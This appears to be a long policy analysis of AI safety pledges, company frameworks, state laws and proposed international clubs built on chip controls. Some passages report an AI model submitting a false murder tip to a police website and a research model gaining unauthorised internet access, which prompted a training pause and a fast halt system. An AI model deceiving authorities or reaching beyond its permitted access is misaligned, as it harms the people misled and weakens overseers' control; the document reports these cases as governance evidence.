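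Companies published safety frameworks, but the frameworks scored poorly in one assessment. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have reached only 52%. Few frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate or said clearly when it would pause development, although thresholds were central to the Seoul text. Several of the researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management and later signed the Paris Call, so their standard is demanding.

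Companies have also changed their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. The argument is reasonable, but it also reflects the free-riding problem that Nordhaus describes for climate treaties. Neither company broke its promise to have a framework, but the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain means less if a company can rewrite the conditions when they start to constrain it.

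Some companies have also published late. In February 2025 xAI published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but the final version came out in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked the model.

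Signing the Seoul commitments does not appear to have separated the careful companies from the rest, though the evidence is limited. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on safety. In its December 2025 grades, the signatories Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind, also a signatory, got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu had signed too, but got a D, the same grade as DeepSeek, which had not signed. Alibaba, another non-signatory, got a D−.

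### Reports under the Hiroshima framework

In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire through which organisations can report how they apply the Hiroshima code. Twenty did so in the first round that spring, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, eight Japanese companies and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not report.

The OECD analysed the answers later that year. Most organisations described some way of assessing risks, and the large technology companies tended to have more elaborate methods. Tools for marking AI-generated content, one of the code's 11 actions, were mostly limited to a few of the largest companies. Nobody scores the reports or checks whether they are true. Companies that do little have no reason to file one, so the 20 that did are not a representative sample.

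A broader measure suggests that the pledges have not made the industry steadily more open, although the companies promised in three separate texts to publish more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall overstates any real decline because the researchers changed the criteria and the set of companies between editions.

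### Which pledges are now law

A pledge and a law can describe the same practice but work very differently. If a company breaks the Paris Call, its critics can complain. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*. The Act also applies whether or not a company signs a pledge, so it covers Meta, which declined to endorse the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025.

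Three American states have passed laws aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The table compares the pledged practices with these laws.

| Pledged practice | Where companies pledged it, or governments called for it | Law that requires something similar |
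|---|---|---|
| Test models for severe risks | White House, Hiroshima, Seoul, Paris | EU, since August 2025 |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Independent evaluation | Hiroshima, Call for Control; Paris "where appropriate" | Illinois, annual audits from 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | Hiroshima, Paris | EU; California within 15 days; New York within 72 hours from 2027 |
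| Protect whistleblowers | Paris, by governments | California; EU |
| Be able to shut a model down | Paris | None of the four, though the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's code of practice also calls for outside evaluation in most cases, but companies can choose another way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

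Legal duties are firmer than pledges but often narrower. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and serious loss of control. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay before they learned of it "unacceptable" (The Business Times, October 2026, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*). Nobody was hurt, so California's 15-day reporting deadline would probably not have applied. The Paris Call comes closer to what the police wanted because it covers AI control incidents and early signals of serious harm. However, it sets no time limit, and Anthropic signed it a month after reporting the case.

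### Did the pledges shape the laws?

The dates suggest that these pledges had little influence on the EU's AI Act itself. The European Parliament had added rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT to its version of the law by June 2023, before the White House commitments and four months before the Hiroshima code. But the code of practice that fills in the Act's details was finished in July 2025, more than a year after the Seoul pledge. It requires developers to write a safety framework with defined levels of risk, and by then most of the companies affected already had one. The pledge probably made this part of the code easier to write and harder to oppose.

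The American government briefly turned a pledge into an obligation. In July 2023, developers of the largest models promised to carry out safety tests. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring them to give the government the results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

California is the clearest case of a pledge feeding into a law that has lasted. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but reported unevenly, so mandatory, standardised reporting was necessary. The law also makes a large developer's promises in its published framework legally binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor had her state's bill amended to resemble California's law.

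Even here, the idea came before the pledge. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, introduced an earlier bill in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required written safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it that September. Wiener's second bill dropped the shutdown requirement and kept to publishing and reporting, which companies were by then doing or had said they would do. Anthropic endorsed it. The Seoul commitments seem to have affected which parts of the proposal could pass.

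Companies have also used voluntary arrangements to argue against new laws. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to testing by the federal government. OpenAI had some reason to worry about conflicting rules, but the proposal would have let companies meet a legal duty by joining a scheme they could leave.

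### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI opposed the California bill that would have required a shutdown capability, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Two years later, after it had already used such a capability, it signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise to have one.

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

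This matches the Paris text almost word for word. Developers promise mechanisms, such as "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", to stop models during training and internal use. A later study would presumably find OpenAI fully compliant, even though the pause began seven weeks before the declaration and a model that got onto the internet is reason enough for it. OpenAI would very likely have much the same system today without the Paris meeting. The drafters may even have based the text on what the leading companies were already doing.

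The Seoul commitments are a slightly more plausible cause, since OpenAI promised in them in 2024 to explain what it would do if a model's risks became intolerable. But it had published its first framework five months earlier.

The promise could still affect companies that had no such system on 9 November. If Cohere or Mistral builds one in the next year and publishes how fast it works, while Google and Meta do not, the Paris Call may deserve some of the credit.

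## Proposals for a democratic club on frontier AI

Governments and companies lose nothing by refusing to sign the Paris Call. Several proposals would create a club whose members penalize outsiders by denying them chips, AI services or customers. Governments have not adopted any of these proposals.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first detailed design, which would certify countries in the way aviation authorities do. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) outlined a bargain modelled loosely on nuclear agreements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and published a fuller version, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. A 2025 plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would start without the United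 States or China. Middle powers are countries with large economies or important technology industries that cannot match American or Chinese AI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

| Design | Members | What outsiders would lose | Rule for members | How members would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Any state, perhaps starting with a few | Sales of AI products to members; possibly chips | License large models, their developers and big data centres | An international body audits each country's regulator |
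| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies, then most willing states | Chips, cloud computing and a share of AI's benefits | Common safety standards for models that could cause a catastrophe | Inspections, peer review and members' own intelligence |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies, then others that meet its standards | Chips, chipmaking equipment and joint defence | Coordinated safety testing; no AI-powered repression | Testing under national law; no international check specified |
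| Middle-power alliance | States with a fifth of world output and population | AI hardware and software, sales of AI services to members, eventually all trade | No development of superintelligence | A separate verification agreement |

### How the designs would work

Trager and colleagues proposed an AI organisation that would certify governments, which would license their own companies. They borrowed their main idea from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether a country's regulator meets international standards, and can restrict that country's airlines if the regulator falls short. In January 2014 it downgraded India, preventing Indian airlines from adding American routes. India hired more flight inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

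Licensing would apply to models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, to the companies that train them, and to data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A thousand of Nvidia's best 2023 chips, running at a third of their top speed, would take about five weeks to perform that many operations. The data centre licence would therefore cover most places where a company could train such a model quickly. Countries without expert regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

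Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to export chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. They acknowledge that if one key market left, others could follow.

The import rule would be difficult to apply. It covers goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, which might include a car part that an engineer designed with the help of such AI. A customs officer could not tell this by inspecting the part.

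O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, added an incentive for poorer countries. Members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. However, a country could take its share and then leave. Access to a model on someone else's servers is safer to share than cash or chips, which are hard to recover, because it is easy to cut off, but it also leaves recipients more dependent.

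Amodei's 2024 essay put more weight on power. It proposed that the coalition secure a lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that supported its aims. The 2026 version adds coordinated rules against biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and members would keep full authority over their own affairs. Amodei does not explain who would judge whether a country met the standards or how members would expel a country that stopped meeting them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that slow its Chinese competitors, although his proposals for mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too.

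### Middle powers without the United States

The 2025 middle-power plan is the most coercive of the four. Members would agree in advance on penalties for dangerous AI research, escalating from export controls to complete economic isolation, and would impose them together so that no single member faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

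The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of world output, so they could meet the first condition. But they have only about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. Adding India would meet the second condition. Without India, they would need something like Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines together. Rich democracies therefore could not start this club by themselves, and any group large enough to do so would include governments with very different interests.

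The United States could also press members one at a time, for example by offering one a trade deal to leave. Collective retaliation deters only if members expect each other to stay.

Another proposal would have middle powers build frontier models together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) says that pooled computing could support competitive models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them may work for American companies, so the figure is a better guide to potential than to current capacity. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which covers the same plan, puts the EU's coordinated computing projects at more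 than €20 billion. By comparison, Amazon alone spent over $100 billion on capital projects in 2025.

The 2026 proposals are more modest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that middle powers cannot match the two leaders in every part of the AI industry and advises against trying to become self-sufficient. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise cooperation among middle powers.

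Others would use these strengths to bargain with Washington. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and advises middle powers to exploit America's need for their help to stay ahead of China. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), the policy researcher points to ASML's machines at one end of the supply chain and, at the other, the factories and clinical trials without which AI's discoveries would have little practical use. Leicht concedes that the United States would still hold more leverage and could try to replace its partners' industries.

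These versions are easier to start, because a partnership on chips or testing needs no population threshold. But they are no longer clubs in the sense of making outsiders follow a safety rule. A middle power that bargains successfully gets better access for itself, though that doesn't necessarily make anyone's models safer.

### Who would have to join for exclusion to hurt

Certification is the most useful design to examine because it can use both main penalties, a ban on AI imports and a ban on chip exports. Suppose the club's members want every country with frontier developers to license those developers. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Chinese companies are some months behind them and make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The penalties therefore have to matter to Washington or Beijing.

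Start with a club that includes the United States but not China. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes how few suppliers matter:

| Input | Main suppliers | Government whose cooperation the club needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
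| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Japan would be the fifth member because Tokyo Electron makes wafer-coating machines. If all five joined, for years outsiders would find it extremely difficult to make leading AI chips in quantity. The United States might achieve this with fewer members, since its export rules also cover some foreign goods.

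But China already faces much of this penalty, whatever it does about AI safety. In the example in the first section, a state joins if staying out is worse for it than following the rule. If China would face the same chip controls after joining, the controls give it no reason to join. To give it one, members would have to promise to sell China chips and equipment once it was certified. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for such exports, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. The export penalty would therefore probably give China little reason to join.

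A ban on AI imports would not cost Chinese developers much, because they give away the weights of many of their best models. A ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI could cost China a great deal, since the EU alone imported about €520 billion of Chinese goods in 2024. But if most manufacturers used AI, the ban would come close to a general trade embargo, which few members would accept. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

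If the United States were outside the club, a joint ban on Alphabet's and Microsoft's AI products by Europe and the richer Asian democracies would hurt both companies, which each earn about half their revenue abroad. But it would also cut members off from the strongest models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects that a gap between frontier and near-frontier systems would put whole industries at a competitive disadvantage, and warns that governments without advanced AI could struggle to handle the volume of AI-generated filings and legal challenges. The ban would therefore not meet Nordhaus's condition that exclusion should do members little harm.

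Members could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment instead. A club with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control the supply of EUV machines and most of the world's advanced chipmaking, and a stoppage would quickly hurt American AI companies. But Taiwan depends on American weapons, Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Dutch EUV maker ASML gets its light sources from San Diego. The governments with the most leverage over the United States would therefore find it hard to use it.

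A club that could hurt outsiders would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and preferably a large market such as the EU. All five except Taiwan, which takes part as a guest, have signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it sets no safety rules. The Paris Call contains safety commitments, but of the five, only the Netherlands and Japan have signed it.

### Does the older record apply to AI?

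Some features of frontier AI make it better suited to a club than the earlier technologies were. A handful of developers lead the field and their chips come from a few factories, whereas spyware vendors and their investors are scattered across dozens of countries. The leading developers also want customers in rich democracies, so a threat to close those markets could influence them in a way that Freedom Online Coalition statements could not influence Iran.

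Trager and colleagues cite a more general reason for optimism, a 2022 review which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Part of this may be a selection effect, since governments may accept trade penalties mostly where they already intend to comply. The aviation example is better evidence, because India changed its conduct after losing its rating.

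Open-weight models weaken the comparison with aviation. An airline has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but a company can copy a model's weights across a border in minutes, and nobody can recall them afterwards. An outsider that loses access to American models can use a Chinese open-weight model, so it loses roughly the value of having models some months more advanced. Leicht's argument implies that even a small gap could become expensive. If so, exclusion would hurt more as economies come to depend on AI, and a club that looks weak now might become stronger.

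AI also changes faster than governments have usually agreed on controls. Nvidia's next generation of chips cut the five weeks in the example above to about two. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, or by letting it spend more time on each answer, so the number of operations used in the first training run is a less reliable guide to what it can do. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold, but frequent adjustment would be hard under a consensus rule like Wassenaar's, and governments can take years to apply what they have agreed to.

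Checking compliance may be the hardest problem. The same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show which they are doing. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, and developers fear that inspectors would learn their secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by leaving inspection of leading companies to the companies' own governments, but other members would then have to trust those governments. O'Keefe mentions proposals for hardware that could verify how someone had used a chip without revealing much else. In 2024 nobody knew how well such hardware would withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

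Military AI makes the gap larger because the certification plan covers only civilian systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence rules because governments often do not publish them, so researchers cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. A club's auditors would have the same difficulty. O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith, but O'Keefe acknowledges that both conditions may stop being true.

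There are good reasons to doubt that the United States would accept limits on itself. It did not sign the Call for Control or the Paris Call, and it has left the Freedom Online Coalition. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). As Fudan describes it, the order separated Americans from foreigners instead of separating coalition members from outsiders, as Amodei proposes. Even a brief suspension gives allies reason to doubt that joining an American-led club would guarantee them access.

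American officials may also see little need for a formal club, since they can already deny chips or models on their own. They lack control over allied suppliers, but they have usually obtained it by bargaining with one or two governments. A club would give allies a say in return, which would appeal only to an administration that valued allied enforcement more than its own freedom to make exceptions.

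### Would a club speed up the race or invite sabotage?

Amodei's entente aims to keep democracies ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and would harm American national security, whatever one's politics. His central concern is that nobody yet knows how to control AI that outperforms people at most tasks. If that remains true, the first country to build such AI gains no lasting advantage, because it may lose control of the system.

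In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, warned that a state that saw a rival close to AI dominance would have strong reasons to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. It could corrupt a training run through hacking or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argued that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. On this view, a coalition that openly sought a decisive lead might provoke its rivals to sabotage its projects.

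Defenders of a club reply that China was pursuing advanced AI and its own chips long before anyone proposed an entente, so the race does not depend on one. They also argue that a coalition with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety, whereas two equal rivals would each fear slowing down. This second argument assumes that the leaders would slow down. Anthropic's retreat from its training promise in February 2026 shows how hard that is even for a company that wants to do it.

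The sabotage argument has its own weaknesses. A rival has to know when a project is close to success, and much of the progress happens in software the rival cannot see. Developers can spread training over several sites and keep copies of their weights. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so the threat may not be believable. Covert interference is easier, but it may delay a project by only weeks.

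Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors and strengthening countries' own economies and armed forces, so their warning applies mainly to clubs that seek dominance. Amodei's coalition combines safety rules with joint military use of AI, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell one purpose from the other. Certifying civilian developers would look less threatening, provided members did not use it as a pretext for denying chips they already intended to withhold.

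### The case for including China from the start

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that Amodei forgets the institutions that came out of the nuclear age. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan adds that inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. A pathogen designed with AI would also spread to members and non-members alike.

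*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan that starts with both superpowers. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. Members would gather their AI chips in declared clusters, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. MIRI, which employs Scher, explains that the coalition could demand an inspection within 24 hours if it had credible concerns, and that a state wanting to leave would first spend 12 months helping to neutralise its clusters.

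MIRI wants both countries in the agreement for mostly practical reasons. Together with their allies, they could prevent almost anyone else from producing state-of-the-art AI chips. If either stayed out, developers could move research there and compete without the burden of safety rules, and researchers could follow. Even a few leading experts could help a country outside the agreement disproportionately, and members would worry about losing more of them. A club of democracies would face all of these problems.

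O'Keefe reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. The American-led club depends on its ability to deny chips, and China is building its own chip industry. If that effort succeeds, the club would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. This suggests that members would get better terms by negotiating while they still control the supply. O'Keefe does not set a date, but a working EUV machine from the Shenzhen project would remove the most important chokepoint.

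Advocates of a democratic club argue that China would use AI for repression and military advantage. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people willing to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to advanced AI. Sharing chips with China on safety grounds could increase its capacity to use AI in these ways. The risk is serious, but it matters more for deciding who gets chips than for deciding who takes part in inspections. An agreement could include China in testing and incident reporting while members kept separate controls on surveillance technology and military hardware.

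Wassenaar is another reason for caution, since admitting Russia gave it a veto that it later used to block new controls. A certification body could avoid this by setting standards by qualified majority, with reserved seats for countries with leading AI industries. Trager and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar, keeping places on its board for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept rules that the other side could pass without it.

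Amodei would begin with democracies and admit others as they met the coalition's standards. Trager and colleagues also accept a small start, because other states may agree in order to avoid being left out. But a club designed without China may become hard for China to join. The draft American letter against joining China's rival AI framework would add to that risk, because a country forced to choose would find it harder to carry proposals between the two groups.

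Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, and argues that this needs the support of both the United States and China. Both are already G20 members, which avoids an argument over admitting them, but the G20 has no inspectors and no penalties for members that ignore its statements.

Middle powers could instead help rival states verify each other's compliance with agreements. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for grant proposals with about $10 million to distribute, lists neutral verification among the roles they could play. A Chinese or American company might show an inspector from a third country what it would never show the rival government. But the countries with the most experience of testing frontier models, such as Britain, are close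 American allies, and Beijing would have to accept them as neutral.
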